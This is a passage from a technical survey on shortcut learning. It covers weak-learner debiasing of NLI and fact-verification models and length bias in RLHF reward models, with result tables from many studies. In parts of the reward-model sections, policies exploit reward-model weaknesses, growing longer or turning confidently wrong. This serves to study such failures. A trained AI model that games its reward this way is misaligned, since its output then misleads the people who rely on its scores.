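*b_j^(α_t) / Σ_k b_k^(α_t)*, where *α_t = 1 − (1 − a) · t / T*.

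The exponent starts at 1 and falls linearly to a minimum *a*. In a product of experts, it works like the weight *g* in the learned-mixin, except that it is the same for every example and follows a fixed schedule. With *a* = 0.8, the value used in the main experiments, a probability of 0.95 falls to 0.90 by the end of training. With *a* = 0, it would fall to one third, and the last steps would be ordinary training.

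The minimum *a* has to stay fairly high. In tests on Quora questions, values down to 0.6 gave a reasonable compromise between ordinary accuracy and accuracy on the challenge set. At lower values the benefit shrank, and at *a* = 0 the model did no better on the challenge set than after ordinary training. The model can learn the shortcut from the easy examples even late in training.

### Known and self-found biases compared

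Utama and colleagues compared their weak learners with published results for hand-built bias-only models. For PAWS, the challenge set for duplicate Quora questions, the table gives separate F1 scores for duplicates and non-duplicates.

| Training method | MNLI | HANS | FEVER Symmetric | PAWS duplicates | PAWS non-duplicates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.5% | 61.5% | 63.1% | 48.7 | 17.6 |
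| Reweighting, known bias | 83.5% | 69.2% | 66.5% | 49.7 | 51.2 |
| Reweighting, weak learner | 81.4% | 68.6% | 65.6% | 43.7 | 69.9 |
| Reweighting, weak learner, annealed | 82.3% | 69.7% | 65.5% | 46.4 | 61.8 |
| Product of experts, known bias | 83.0% | 67.9% | 66.2% | 50.3 | 61.2 |
| Product of experts, weak learner | 80.7% | 68.5% | 65.3% | 44.1 | 69.4 |
| Product of experts, weak learner, annealed | 81.9% | 66.8% | 65.8% | 47.4 | 59.8 |

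Debiasing with the weak learner worked about as well on HANS as debiasing with a model designed around word overlap, but it lost about 2 more points on MNLI. Annealing recovered roughly half of those points. With confidence regularization, the choice of bias-only model made little difference on either test.

The comparison on FEVER is less reliable, because the known-bias score for the product of experts comes from Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues, who probably used the older version of the test. The hand-built model gained almost 10 points over its own baseline, and the weak learner gained 2.

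On PAWS, debiasing with the weak learner greatly improved the score for non-duplicates but lowered the score for duplicates. After ordinary training, BERT labels nearly every PAWS pair a duplicate. The debiased model does this much less often, but it also misses many real duplicates. On ordinary Quora questions, the F1 score for duplicates also fell, from 87.9 to 77.4 with a product of experts. With the hand-built model, it fell only to 84.3.

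A challenge set covers one bias, so Utama and colleagues also tested their MNLI models on four other NLI datasets, without adjusting any settings. They had trained these models with confidence regularization.

| Dataset | Ordinary training | Known overlap bias | Weak learner | Weak learner, annealed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SICK | 55.2% | +1.2 | +3.0 | +2.1 |
| RTE | 63.6% | −0.5 | +0.5 | +0.6 |
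| GLUE diagnostic set | 58.6% | −0.6 | +0.4 | +0.5 |
| SciTail | 65.4% | +1.4 | +0.4 | +1.0 |

The weak learner improved accuracy on all four, by 1.1 points on average, while the overlap model raised it on two and lowered it on two. This supports the argument that an expert's description can be too narrow, although most of the differences are small and the results don't include a measure of variation between runs.

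The weak learner was fairly stable. Ten weak learners trained on different samples of MNLI scored between 61% and 65%, apart from a rare one that guessed at random. They got 72% to 77% right on examples that a hypothesis-only classifier solves and 48% to 50% on the rest. Dividing the data by word overlap instead gave ranges of 79% to 85% and 56% to 59%. The weak learners had therefore picked up both known biases. Even their lower scores were well above the third expected from guessing, so they had probably learned part of the task too.

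### A smaller model trained on all the data

Sanh and colleagues limited the size of the weak learner instead of its training data. They used TinyBERT, which has two layers and about 4 million parameters, compared with 110 million in the main BERT model. They trained it on all of MNLI, where it reached 67% accuracy.

To find out what it had learned, they took 1,000 training examples on which it was confidently wrong and sorted them by hand.

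| TinyBERT's wrong prediction | Share of the 1,000 errors | Share with the known cue |
|---|---|---|
| Contradiction | 46% | 43% had a negation in the hypothesis |
| Entailment | 51% | 43% had high word overlap |
| Neutral | 3% | – |

The percentages in the last column are shares of all 1,000 examples, so the two known biases account for up to 86% of the errors. In one typical error, the premise is a question about what explains a book's "stunning logical inconsistencies", and the hypothesis is that nothing can explain them. The correct label is entailment, but TinyBERT predicted contradiction.

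The sorting is good evidence that TinyBERT found these two biases, but weaker evidence that it found little else. Sanh and colleagues looked for patterns already described in the literature, and they counted five shared words as high overlap, which many long sentence pairs would have anyway. They also noticed that words such as "dull" and "boring" often led to a prediction of contradiction, which may be a new cue, but they did not pursue it.

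They then used TinyBERT in a product of experts. A second version added the main model's ordinary cross-entropy loss with a weight of 0.3. All figures in the table are averages over six runs.

| Model | MNLI | HANS, entailed | HANS, non-entailed | MNLI hard subset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyBERT alone | 66.9% | 99.8% | 0.4% | 46.7% |
| BERT, ordinary training | 84.5% | 98.1% | 26.7% | 77.0% |
| BERT, product of experts | 81.4% | 81.1% | 56.4% | 76.5% |
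| BERT, both losses | 83.3% | 94.5% | 41.4% | 77.6% |

Accuracy on non-entailed HANS pairs more than doubled, but the model lost 17 points on entailed pairs and 3 on MNLI. Accuracy on all of HANS rose from 62.4% to 68.8%. Adding the ordinary loss restored most of the lost accuracy but removed about half of the gain on non-entailed pairs.

The product of experts alone did not improve accuracy on the hard subset, even though nearly half of TinyBERT's confident errors involved negation. Evidently, a weak learner can detect a bias even when the ensemble fails to remove its effect. In Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues' experiments, a purpose-built hypothesis-only model had raised accuracy on the corresponding mismatched subset by 1.7 points.

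Using TinyBERT as the weak model raised the main model's accuracy on FEVER Symmetric from 55.1% to 60.0% and lowered its accuracy on ordinary FEVER examples from 85.6% to 82.0%. The 4.9-point gain is about half of what Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues reported for a claim-only model, but close to what Mendelson and Belinkov found with the same method.

Transfer results were mixed when Sanh and colleagues trained BERT on SNLI with the same method and chose settings on each target's development data. Accuracy rose from 69.7% to 74.1% on SciTail but fell from 55.3% to 49.3% on the GLUE diagnostic set and from 81.2% to 78.1% on the hard SNLI subset. With both losses, accuracy was 53.3% on the diagnostic set and 82.0% on hard SNLI.

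### How weak the weak learner has to be

These methods need no description of the bias, but they assume that the model learns the bias sooner than the task, or that a smaller model can learn it. Sanh and colleagues tested the effect of the weak learner's size, using models with up to 41 million parameters. As the weak learner grew, the main model at first did better on HANS and slightly worse on MNLI.

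With the largest weak learner, the main model scored 97% on non-entailed HANS pairs, but only 3% on entailed pairs and 28% on MNLI, where random guessing would give about 33%. It had learned to avoid predicting entailment on HANS and could no longer do the task it was trained for. It would look like the most successful model in the study if judged only by the non-entailed pairs, which are designed to expose reliance on word overlap.

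Xiong and colleagues' formula predicts this outcome when a weak learner has learned most of the task and is overconfident. Sanh and colleagues' weak learner predicts on its own training examples, so a larger one that has partly memorised them is likely to be overconfident.

It is hard to choose the right size for the weak learner without a challenge set. Accuracy on MNLI falls as the weak learner grows, so choosing by that accuracy would always lead to the smallest one, or none at all. Ghaddar, Langlais and colleagues (2021), in *End-to-End Self-Debiasing Framework for Robust NLU Training*, acknowledge that they tuned their settings on the challenge sets, and list Sanh and colleagues among the earlier groups that did so.

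Utama and colleagues avoided this with the rule described above, which needs only the training data. They tried one to five passes through 500 to 2,000 examples and looked for a confident weak learner with an accuracy between 60% and 70%. TinyBERT's 67% on MNLI also falls in this range. But the rule assumes that shortcuts solve a similar share of every dataset, and word overlap alone solves almost 80% of the Quora dataset. The range is therefore still a guess about the bias, though a much vaguer one than a list of features.

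### Using the main model's lower layers

Ghaddar and colleagues built a weak learner into the main model by attaching a small classifier to the third of BERT's twelve layers, because the lower layers mainly encode words and simple syntax. The classifier adds about half a million parameters and trains together with the main model. Examples that are easy for the classifier count for less in the main model's loss, and the method adds noise to the words the classifier relies on most.

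This classifier also learned more than shortcuts. In one MNLI contradiction, one sentence says that a man's knees were bothering him and the other says that he was "in tip-top condition". No obvious cue reveals the label, but the classifier gave the correct one a probability of 0.77. When training the classifier, Ghaddar and colleagues gave less weight to examples that the main model still found difficult, which reduced this probability to almost zero. Without this step, the main model's HANS accuracy was 64.6% instead of 71.2%.

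*A Simple yet Effective Self-Debiasing Framework for Transformer Models* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) uses the model's own fourth layer as the weak model. During training, its DeRC method adds the fourth layer's representation of the sentence pair to the top layer's before the final classifier. At test time, it uses the top layer alone. Training therefore does little to make the top layer encode what the fourth layer already supplies. A variant, DePoE, combines the two layers' predictions in a product of experts.

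| Method | MNLI | HANS | Quora | PAWS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary BERT | 84.5% | 62.3% | 91.0% | 33.5% |
| Utama and colleagues, annealed reweighting | 82.3% | 69.7% | 85.2% | 57.4% |
| Ghaddar and colleagues | 83.2% | 71.2% | 90.2% | 46.5% |
| DePoE | 83.6% | 62.6% | 79.7% | 59.2% |
| DeRC | 82.8% | 72.6% | 88.4% | 59.8% |

DeRC gave the best results on both challenge sets, with a moderate loss of accuracy elsewhere. The product of experts applied to the same layer lost 11 points on Quora and gained almost nothing on HANS.

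The choice of layer still drew on an expert's description of the bias. Wang and colleagues looked for a layer that performed very differently on Quora pairs where word overlap pointed to the right answer and pairs where it pointed to the wrong one. They avoided the lowest two layers because those might miss biases that involve syntax. The choice mattered little, since DeRC worked well with every layer from the first to the seventh. They acknowledge that the fourth layer contains some genuine features, which the top layer may fail to learn.

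### Learning from Failure and Just Train Twice

Two related methods use a biased model to choose which examples to emphasise, without multiplying any probabilities. Learning from Failure, also from 2020, trains two models side by side. The first uses a loss that favours examples it already finds easy:

*(1 − b_y^q) / q*, with *q* between 0 and 1.

The gradient of this loss is the ordinary gradient multiplied by *b_y^q*. At *q* = 0.7, an example whose correct label has a probability of 0.90 keeps 93% of its influence, and one with a probability of 0.10 keeps 20%. The first model therefore becomes more and more committed to whatever it learned early. The second model weights each example by

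*log b_y / (log b_y + log p_y)*,

which is the first model's share of the two models' combined loss. If the second model gives the correct label a probability of 0.50, the weight is 0.13 when the first model gives it 0.90, and 0.77 when the first model gives it 0.10.

*Just Train Twice* (Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues, 2021) simplifies the idea. It trains an ordinary model for a limited number of passes, collects the training examples that model gets wrong, and trains a second model on data in which those examples are repeated many times.

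Just Train Twice measured worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on whichever combination of label and shortcut the model handles worst. In the Waterbirds dataset, the task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds, and the shortcut is a background of water or land. In CelebA, the task is to recognise blond hair in photographs of celebrities, and the shortcut is gender, because few of the men are blond. The method raised worst-group accuracy from 72.6% to 86.7% on Waterbirds, from 47.2% to 81.1% on CelebA, and from 67.9% to 72.6% on MNLI, where the shortcut was negation.

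### Group labels in the validation data

Neither method requires knowledge of the shortcut during training, but both have settings to choose, such as how long to train the first model. Liu and colleagues chose them using validation data with a group label on every example. They then chose them again using average validation accuracy, which needs no group labels.

| Method | Waterbirds, with group labels | Waterbirds, without | CelebA, with group labels | CelebA, without |
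|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning from Failure | 78.0% | 44.1% | 77.2% | 24.4% |
| Just Train Twice | 86.7% | 62.5% | 81.1% | 40.6% |

Without the labels, both methods did worse than the 72.6% and 47.2% of ordinary training, so someone still had to name the shortcut, only at a later stage. A few labelled examples can be enough, since Just Train Twice kept its score on Waterbirds with 119, but whoever labels them has to know what to label.

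Even the size of the improvement is uncertain, because it depends heavily on the baseline. Tsirigotis and colleagues list an ordinarily trained model, selected with group labels, that reached 86.7% on Waterbirds and 77.8% on CelebA. It matches Just Train Twice on Waterbirds and comes close on CelebA. Liu and colleagues' ordinary model, also tuned with group labels, was much worse.

Tsirigotis and colleagues' method, which needs no group labels, reached 86.1% on Waterbirds and 86.5% on CelebA. The logit-correction method it builds on scored 90.5% and 88.1% with labelled validation data.

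By 2026 several methods did well without group labels. *Let Samples Sing in Chorus* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports worst-group accuracies of 93.1% on Waterbirds, 89.1% on CelebA and 75.3% on MNLI for its method, CHORD. Group DRO, an established method that uses group labels in both training and validation, scores slightly lower on Waterbirds (91.4%) and CelebA (88.9%) but higher on MNLI (77.7%). CHORD uses the validation split, without group labels, to fit its corrections and retrain the final classifier, so its scores may also depend on how balanced that split is.

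### When easy examples are not the biased ones

A weak learner finds a shortcut only if the shortcut is easier to learn than the task. *Let Samples Speak* (2025), which introduces another method for unknown biases, states this openly as its "strong spurious assumption": a model becomes biased only when the spurious features are stronger than the genuine ones. Fazla and Hashemi (2026), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing*, derive a condition for a simplified neural network with two labels. Let α be the share of training examples in which the shortcut agrees with the label, and let β_s and β_c be the strengths of the shortcut and the genuine feature. If

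*β_s · (2α − 1) > β_c*,

then early in training the network gets the examples that follow the shortcut right, on average, and the counterexamples wrong.

If the shortcut agrees with the label in 95% of the examples, it needs to be only about 1.1 times as strong as the genuine feature. The required ratio rises to 2.5 at 70% agreement and to 10 at 55%, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that a weak learner will find a subtle or less consistent bias. Fazla and Hashemi still use a method closely related to the product of experts, in which the bias-only model is trained to favour low-loss examples. They use the two models' losses to select informative examples. Training an ordinary model on only the selected 10% of Waterbirds improved its worst-group accuracy by 11.3 points.

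The opposite problem arises when the genuine feature is the easy one. This happened with EIIL on Lin and colleagues' second set of coloured digits, where colour was the genuine feature.

Models also make errors for reasons other than a shortcut. Liu and colleagues found that the worst group made up 19.1% of the examples that Just Train Twice emphasises on Waterbirds, compared with 1.2% of the training data. On MNLI, the share rose only from 1.0% to 2.2%, so nearly all the emphasised examples came from other groups. In Waterbirds, images of waterbirds on water follow the shortcut, but they were 2.4 times as common among the errors as in the training data, probably because waterbirds are rare in that data. Emphasising these images still helped, since removing them from the error set lowered worst-group accuracy from 86.7% to 80.7%.

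Amirkhani and Pilehvar showed that the main model does not always use the shortcut on an example that a weak learner gets right. They compared the models by deleting one word at a time and recording how much each deletion changed the score for the correct label. TinyBERT and an ordinary BERT differed most often on FEVER, which may help explain why TinyBERT gave a smaller improvement there than a claim-only model. The two models usually relied on the same cues for contradictions, and differed most often on claims that the evidence supported. Amirkhani and Pilehvar therefore suggest discounting supported claims less. They caution that a main model that differs from TinyBERT may still use another shortcut.

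A weak model's errors cannot point to counterexamples if the training data has none. On Tsirigotis and colleagues' photographs, which lacked some combinations of shape and colour, Just Train Twice scored 48.9%, about 1 percentage point more than ordinary training.

Li and colleagues measured how unreliable a model's errors can be. They retrained an ordinary model's final classifier on equal numbers of CelebA examples that the model had classified correctly and incorrectly. Worst-group accuracy was 44.4%, slightly below the ordinary model's 47.2%. They attribute such failures to mislabelled and intrinsically difficult examples, which get mixed up with the counterexamples.

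CHORD adds a check before emphasising any example. Several separately pretrained networks each divide every class into typical and unusual examples. For each division, CHORD shrinks the differences between the two parts in the features of the model being debiased, then emphasises only the examples that this moves back to their correct class. Applied to the same error-based division, the check raised worst-group accuracy from 44.4% to 82.3%, and adding divisions from other networks raised it to 84.5%. Accuracy reached 89.1% with CHORD's usual way of dividing the classes, but only 75.3% when random divisions replaced those from the pretrained networks. CHORD cannot help if the original model never learned the genuine features, because it retrains only the final classifier.

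## Response length in reward models

The reward models that score a chatbot's responses during training learn from people's choices between pairs of responses, and people choose the longer one somewhat more often. Even a weak tendency to favor longer responses matters in a reward model, because the chatbot is then trained to get the highest score it can. Shen, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *Loose lips sink ships*, used a product of experts to keep reward models from learning this tendency.

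### From pairs of responses to a score

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) starts from a language model that has already learned to follow instructions. Developers collect two responses to each prompt, and a person marks the better one. The reward model reads a prompt *x* and a response *y* and produces one number, *r(x, y)*. The Bradley-Terry model, a 1952 statistical model of comparisons, turns two such numbers into the probability that a person prefers the first response:

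*P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = exp(r₁) / (exp(r₁) + exp(r₂)) = σ(r₁ − r₂)*,

where *σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))* is the sigmoid function. Training minimises −log σ(*r_w* − *r_l*), where *r_w* is the reward of the preferred response and *r_l* that of the rejected one. Only the difference between the two rewards matters.

In the next stage, the chatbot (the "policy") writes responses, and an algorithm such as proximal policy optimization (PPO) adjusts it to increase their reward. A penalty of strength β discourages large changes from the starting model.

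Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, measured how a slight preference for length grows. They used three datasets: WebGPT (human judgements of answers to general questions), Stack (technical answers ranked by upvotes) and RLCD (synthetic conversations). The reward models were unsure about most training pairs. Their confident predictions, including the wrong ones, mostly favoured the longer response. Among eight responses to the same prompt, the correlation between reward and length was 0.72 on WebGPT, 0.55 on Stack and 0.67 on RLCD.

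The policy then amplifies the preference because it controls how much it writes. Suppose people prefer the longer response 60% of the time, and the reward model has learned only this. It gives the longer response an advantage of log(0.6/0.4), or 0.41. The policy that best balances reward against the penalty multiplies each response's original probability by a factor proportional to exp(*r*/β). At β = 0.04, the value Singhal and colleagues used, this advantage multiplies the odds of the longer response over the shorter one by about 25,000. Real training stops far short of this optimum, but it also shifts the policy toward longer responses.

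| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs in which the longer response is preferred | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| Mean tokens before and after PPO | 100 → 230 | 203 → 257 | 59 → 94 |
| Share of the reward gain left at equal length | 2% | 53% | 27% |
| Win rate over the starting model, ordinary PPO | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Win rate over the starting model, length-only reward | 56% | 59% | 64% |

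For the last row, the researchers replaced the reward model with a formula that rewards responses for approaching a target length. The results did about as well with simulated judges as those of ordinary PPO, although such judges may themselves be biased towards longer responses. Length inflation also occurs with newer models. In *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026), ordinary training against a reward model increased Qwen3-8B's average response length on one benchmark from 1,171 to 2,343 tokens. Rescaling the reward kept the average at 1,178 tokens, while the benchmark score still rose from 77.2 to 92.8.

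Singhal and colleagues balanced the data by removing pairs until longer and shorter responses won equally often at each difference in length. On WebGPT, the correlation with length disappeared, but the reward model's accuracy fell from 61.5% to 52.6%, barely better than guessing. On RLCD, the correlation fell only from 0.67 to 0.62.

### Multiplying two preference models

Shen and colleagues kept all the data and added a bias-only expert. To see what a product of experts does to pairs, let Δ_m be the main expert's reward for the first response minus its reward for the second, and let Δ_b be the same difference for the bias-only expert. The two experts give the first response probabilities of σ(Δ_m) and σ(Δ_b), and the second response σ(−Δ_m) and σ(−Δ_b). Multiplying and rescaling gives

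*σ(Δ_m) σ(Δ_b) / [σ(Δ_m) σ(Δ_b) + σ(−Δ_m) σ(−Δ_b)]*.

Because σ(*z*)/σ(−*z*) = e^*z*, this simplifies to

*σ(Δ_m + Δ_b)*.

The product therefore adds the two reward differences inside the sigmoid. It needs no correction for unequal label frequencies, because the order of the two responses is arbitrary.

Suppose the main expert favours the preferred response by 0.5, and the bias-only expert favours the longer response by 1.0. The last column is one minus the combined probability, which measures how strongly training pushes the main expert to widen its margin.

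| Pair | Δ_m + Δ_b | Combined probability of the preferred response | Push |
|---|---|---|---|
| No bias-only expert | 0.5 | 0.62 | 0.38 |
| Preferred response is longer | 0.5 + 1.0 | 0.82 | 0.18 |
| Preferred response is shorter | 0.5 − 1.0 | 0.38 | 0.62 |

Pairs in which the shorter response won now count for more, and if the bias-only expert is calibrated, the pushes cancel as they did for the planted phrase in SNLI. For example, longer responses might win 60 of 100 pairs, with the bias-only expert giving them an advantage of 0.41. An untrained main expert then receives 60 pushes of 0.40 towards length and 40 pushes of 0.60 away from it, a total of 24 in each direction.

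The formula printed in the paper instead takes the logarithm of each reward, which is undefined for the negative rewards in the paper's results. The pairwise form above follows from the Bradley-Terry model.

### Shen and colleagues' two experts

The main expert was a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA or BLOOMZ model, and the bias-only expert was a 560-million-parameter BLOOMZ model. Shen and colleagues gave the bias-only expert a higher learning rate because earlier work suggested that small models with high learning rates learn simpler patterns. They describe this rate as typically three times the main expert's, but the settings they list are 8 × 10⁻⁶ and 5 × 10⁻⁶, a ratio of 1.6. They also added random Gaussian noise to the bias-only expert's input embeddings, the vectors that represent each token. The noise obscures what the words mean but leaves the number of tokens unchanged.

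The two experts trained together on the combined loss, and only the main expert supplied rewards during PPO. The table shows results for Alpaca, an instruction-tuned version of LLaMA. The datasets are HH-RLHF, Anthropic's dataset of helpful and harmless responses, and rm-static, which is derived from HH-RLHF. The paper gives no unit for length, but the figures are probably characters, since outputs were limited to 512 tokens. A separate reward model based on GPT-J produced the scores.

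| Alpaca policy | HH-RLHF: length | HH-RLHF: score | rm-static: length | rm-static: score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before PPO | 513 | 0.191 | 532 | 0.193 |
| Ordinary reward model | 689 | 0.241 | 721 | 0.291 |
| Main expert | 586 | 0.221 | 617 | 0.289 |
| Bias-only expert | 684 | 0.148 | 713 | 0.152 |

The main expert thus prevented more than half of the growth in length, with a slightly lower outside score. Its policy had a win rate of 57.5% against ordinary PPO when humans judged the responses on HH-RLHF, counting ties as half a win, and 59.6% when GPT-4 judged them. Its human-judged win rate against the model before PPO was only 54.2%, so ordinary PPO may have made the responses slightly worse by human judgment. The human evaluation used few samples, and the paper reports no uncertainty estimates.

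Ordinary PPO had lengthened the other two policies' responses much less, so there was less added length to remove. On HH-RLHF, average response length fell from 503 to 485 for LLaMA and from 513 to 507 for BLOOMZ. The rank correlation between reward and length fell from 0.39 to 0.24 for BLOOMZ, from 0.18 to 0.14 for Alpaca and only from 0.26 to 0.24 for LLaMA.

### What the small expert learned

The method requires the small bias-only expert to learn length and little else. Training a policy against that expert alone gives some evidence that it does. The policy's responses became almost as long as those from ordinary PPO, but their score on an outside evaluation fell below the starting model's, so the expert evidently rewards length and is a poor guide to quality.

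The bias-only expert's accuracy suggests that it learned much more than length. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (Zhao, Cai and colleagues, 2025) reports that the preferred response is longer in 58% of rm-static's test pairs, so a model that uses only length should be right about 58% of the time. In Shen and colleagues' tests with BLOOMZ, the bias-only expert scored between 66.6% and 66.7%, compared with 66.9% for an ordinary reward model. Their size comparison gives the following accuracies.

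| Model size | Bias-only expert | Main expert |
|---|---|---|
| 560 million | 56.4% | 57.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 59.3% | 59.8% |
| 3 billion | 62.3% | 63.2% |
| 7.1 billion | 66.7% | 67.5% |

The paper does not specify whether the listed sizes refer to the main expert, the bias-only expert or both. If they refer to both, the 560-million-parameter bias-only expert did about as well as length alone would, but the main expert was hardly better. Whichever sizes are meant, the two experts are within one percentage point of each other in every row. One would expect a larger gap if one had learned length and the other quality.

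Joint training may explain why the two experts are so similar. The combined loss depends only on the sum Δ_m + Δ_b, so it does not determine what each expert learns. If an ordinary reward model would assign a reward difference of 1.0 to a pair of responses, two experts that contribute 0.5 each reach the same loss. If they split every pair this way, both rank all responses exactly as the ordinary model does, including its preference for length. Clark and colleagues and He and colleagues avoided this by training the bias-only model first and freezing it, and Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues gave it a separate loss. Shen and colleagues list only the combined loss, so what each expert learns depends on size, learning rate and noise.

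Another result suggests that the separation between the experts was incomplete. On rm-static, both debiased reward models gave their highest scores to the Alpaca policy trained against the bias-only expert. If the experts had learned different things, the debiased models should have given higher scores to a policy trained on their own kind of reward. Responses did get shorter, but the experiments don't establish that this came from isolating length in the bias-only expert.

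Shen and colleagues already knew about the length bias, although they write that a weak learner can capture the shortcut "without any prior information about the length of sentences". They didn't give the expert a token count, but they had identified length as the problem, chose noise that preserves it, and judged the result by it. As with TinyBERT on MNLI, a weak learner picks up whatever is easy to learn from the data, and someone still has to find out what that was. They could have used an expert whose only input is the number of tokens, since it cannot learn anything except length.

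### Fitting the length curve explicitly

Zhao and colleagues built such a model. Their method, FiMi-RM, has three stages:

1. **Warm-up.** They train an ordinary reward model and deliberately leave its length bias in place.
2. **Fitting.** A small network receives only the response's length in tokens, encoded as 32 numbers, and outputs a predicted reward *r̂*. Its loss is −|ρ(*r*, *r̂*)|, where ρ is the Pearson correlation with the reward model's actual output. The network can learn a curve of any shape.
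3. **Debiasing.** The reward model trains on its usual Bradley-Terry loss plus |ρ(*r*, *r̂*)|, which penalises any remaining correlation with the curve. The two models take turns, switching every eight steps, so that the curve keeps up with the changing reward model.

The fitted curve rose almost in a straight line up to about 100 tokens, then flattened and in some cases fell slightly. A fixed penalty per token fits this shape poorly. If the reward rises by 1 over the first 100 tokens and then stays level, a penalty of 0.01 per token removes the bias up to 100 tokens but subtracts 2 points too many from a 300-token response.

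Zhao and colleagues compared FiMi-RM with a per-token penalty and with ODIN, which trains separate output heads for length and quality, then discards the length head. They tested accuracy separately on pairs where the preferred response was longer and pairs where it was shorter. They also had each reward model choose the best of eight responses. GPT-4 then compared the chosen responses with the model's responses without this selection, giving a win rate that was adjusted for length.

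| Reward model | Preferred is longer | Preferred is shorter | Win rate | Mean tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Qwen2.5-7B** | | | | |
| Ordinary | 80.7% | 56.9% | 68.3% | 148 |
| Length penalty | 79.8% | 59.0% | 69.2% | 144 |
| ODIN | 78.6% | 59.5% | 71.4% | 115 |
| FiMi-RM | 73.6% | 65.7% | 72.6% | 125 |
| **Gemma2-9B** | | | | |
| Ordinary | 80.9% | 47.6% | 62.9% | 179 |
| Length penalty | 79.4% | 51.8% | 62.7% | 158 |
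| ODIN | 76.8% | 56.7% | 63.5% | 168 |
| FiMi-RM | 69.1% | 66.4% | 66.7% | 123 |

The ordinary Gemma reward model was right less than half the time when the shorter response was better. FiMi-RM nearly closed the accuracy gap between these pairs and those where the longer response was better, while overall accuracy changed by less than a percentage point. The researchers also used the reward models to relabel preference pairs and trained policies directly on those labels. The length-adjusted win rate rose from 58.6% to 62.2% with Qwen and from 57.4% to 59.5% with Gemma, and responses became about 30% shorter. They did not test PPO, which keeps optimizing the policy against the reward model and can therefore exploit its weaknesses.

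Unlike Shen and colleagues' small expert, the fitting network cannot learn about content. However, FiMi-RM treats the whole relationship between length and reward as a bias and applies one curve to every prompt, so a request for a one-word answer and a request for a detailed explanation receive the same correction.

### When length is a real merit

By He and colleagues' definition, length is a bias only if its relationship to quality changes after training, and part of that relationship may not change. Zhao and colleagues concede that people often prefer detailed answers for good reason, that detailed answers tend to be longer, and that users sometimes ask for length explicitly. They leave open whether the correlation between length and reward should be zero. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) leaves much more of the correlation in place,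 reporting 0.468 for its own method, the lowest among those it compared.

An experiment by Singhal and colleagues suggests how length and quality can be connected. When they chose the longest of eight WebGPT responses, the chosen responses averaged 141 tokens and had a win rate of 48% against the starting model. When they trained the policy with a length-only reward, its responses were shorter, averaging 118 tokens, but had a win rate of 56%. They suspect that the penalty for moving away from the starting model ruled out repetitive padding, so the policy had to become more descriptive to write more.

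Removing the useful part of the length signal can make a reward model worse. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments by Bu and colleagues in which data balancing and a two-headed model both weakened the correlation with length, but also lowered overall accuracy and more than doubled the failure rate on prompts for which annotators favoured the longer response. Bu and colleagues instead keep the length score and learn how much weight to give it for each prompt, much as the learned-mixin sets *g* for each example. In a single run, a GPT-4o judge preferred the resulting policy, which also gave shorter responses, in 37% of comparisons and the ordinary one in 28%. The learned weight makes the correction more precise, but people still had to identify length as the feature to correct.

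### Newer tests of length correction

By 2026, several strong reward models had the opposite bias, against long answers. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models on school mathematics problems, where extra words cannot make an answer more correct. They compared an incorrect answer with a correct one of similar length, then with a wordier version of that correct answer (about 477 words instead of 171). An older model based on DeBERTa did no better than chance on the first comparison but usually chose the correct answer when it was wordy. Several newer models did worse when the correct answer was wordy, and sometimes preferred a concise wrong one. The developers of these newer models had curated the training data to remove the preference for length.

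Fein and colleagues' own correction changes the trained reward model's internal representations. They average the representations of wordy answers, subtract the average for concise ones, and remove the resulting direction from every response's representation before the model computes a reward. This can correct a bias toward either long or short answers. On a general benchmark, the rank correlation between reward and length fell from 0.61 to 0.07 for the DeBERTa model but rose slightly, from 0.27 to 0.31, for one newer model. Average accuracy over the five models fell from 70.1% to 69.3%.

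A correction can also lower the correlation it targets and still make a reward model choose worse responses. Lamparth and colleagues retested a method that, like FiMi-RM, fits a curve between length and reward, but subtracts it after training. Across all prompts pooled, the average correlation with length fell from 0.316 to 0.037. They then had each reward model choose the best of 64 responses to the same prompt. Among responses to one prompt, the average strength of the correlation rose slightly, from 0.103 to 0.116. All four newer models scored shorter responses higher, though on mathematics problems they scored longer ones higher. The corrected reward models chose significantly worse responses than the uncorrected ones in two of five cases and better ones in two. Removing a direction did better in four of five cases, but largely the same researchers developed that method. The test did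 not include FiMi-RM, which could have the same weakness because it also measures correlation over batches that mix prompts.

A policy exploits a reward's length bias whether it favours short or long responses. *Unlocking the Critic* (2026) trained a policy with a reward that initially favoured short responses, and tested four levels of correction. From no correction to full correction, response length changed by −35%, −4%, +13% and +34%.

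A length penalty that works as intended can still shift the problem elsewhere, as happened when classifiers lost one of several shortcuts. Lamparth and colleagues trained Llama 3.2 3B against a current reward model with and without a fixed penalty per token, running each setting four times.

| | No penalty | Strongest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Mean tokens | 204 | 170 |
| Multiple-choice accuracy (MMLU) | 61% | 62% |
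| Trivia questions answered correctly | 56% | 41% |
| Average stated confidence | 80% | 84% |

The policy's responses became shorter, more confident and more often wrong. The researchers suggest that the penalty discouraged expressions of doubt, which add length and tend to receive lower scores from reward models. They did not test this explanation directly, and they used only one policy, reward model and training dataset. They also surveyed 30 published corrections, including those of Shen and colleagues and Zhao and colleagues, and found that none had been tested on enough other features, such as confidence and agreement with the user, to rule out a similar shift.

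## Reward-model biases that had to be discovered first

Length was easy to name and measure, but many other features might influence a reward model, and nobody has a complete list. Research from late 2025 and 2026 aims to correct some of these less obvious biases, and in a few cases to find them first. The methods differ mainly in what a person has to supply in advance.

### RM-Bench

Several of the studies use RM-Bench, a benchmark that separates style from correctness. According to *Patterning in Practice* (Wang, Donoway and Murfet, 2026), it covers chat, code, mathematics and safety, and each prompt comes with a better and a worse response. Both responses exist in three styles: short, detailed in plain text, and detailed with Markdown (headings, lists and bold type). Pairing every style of the better response with every style of the worse one gives nine comparisons, which are divided into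 three splits.

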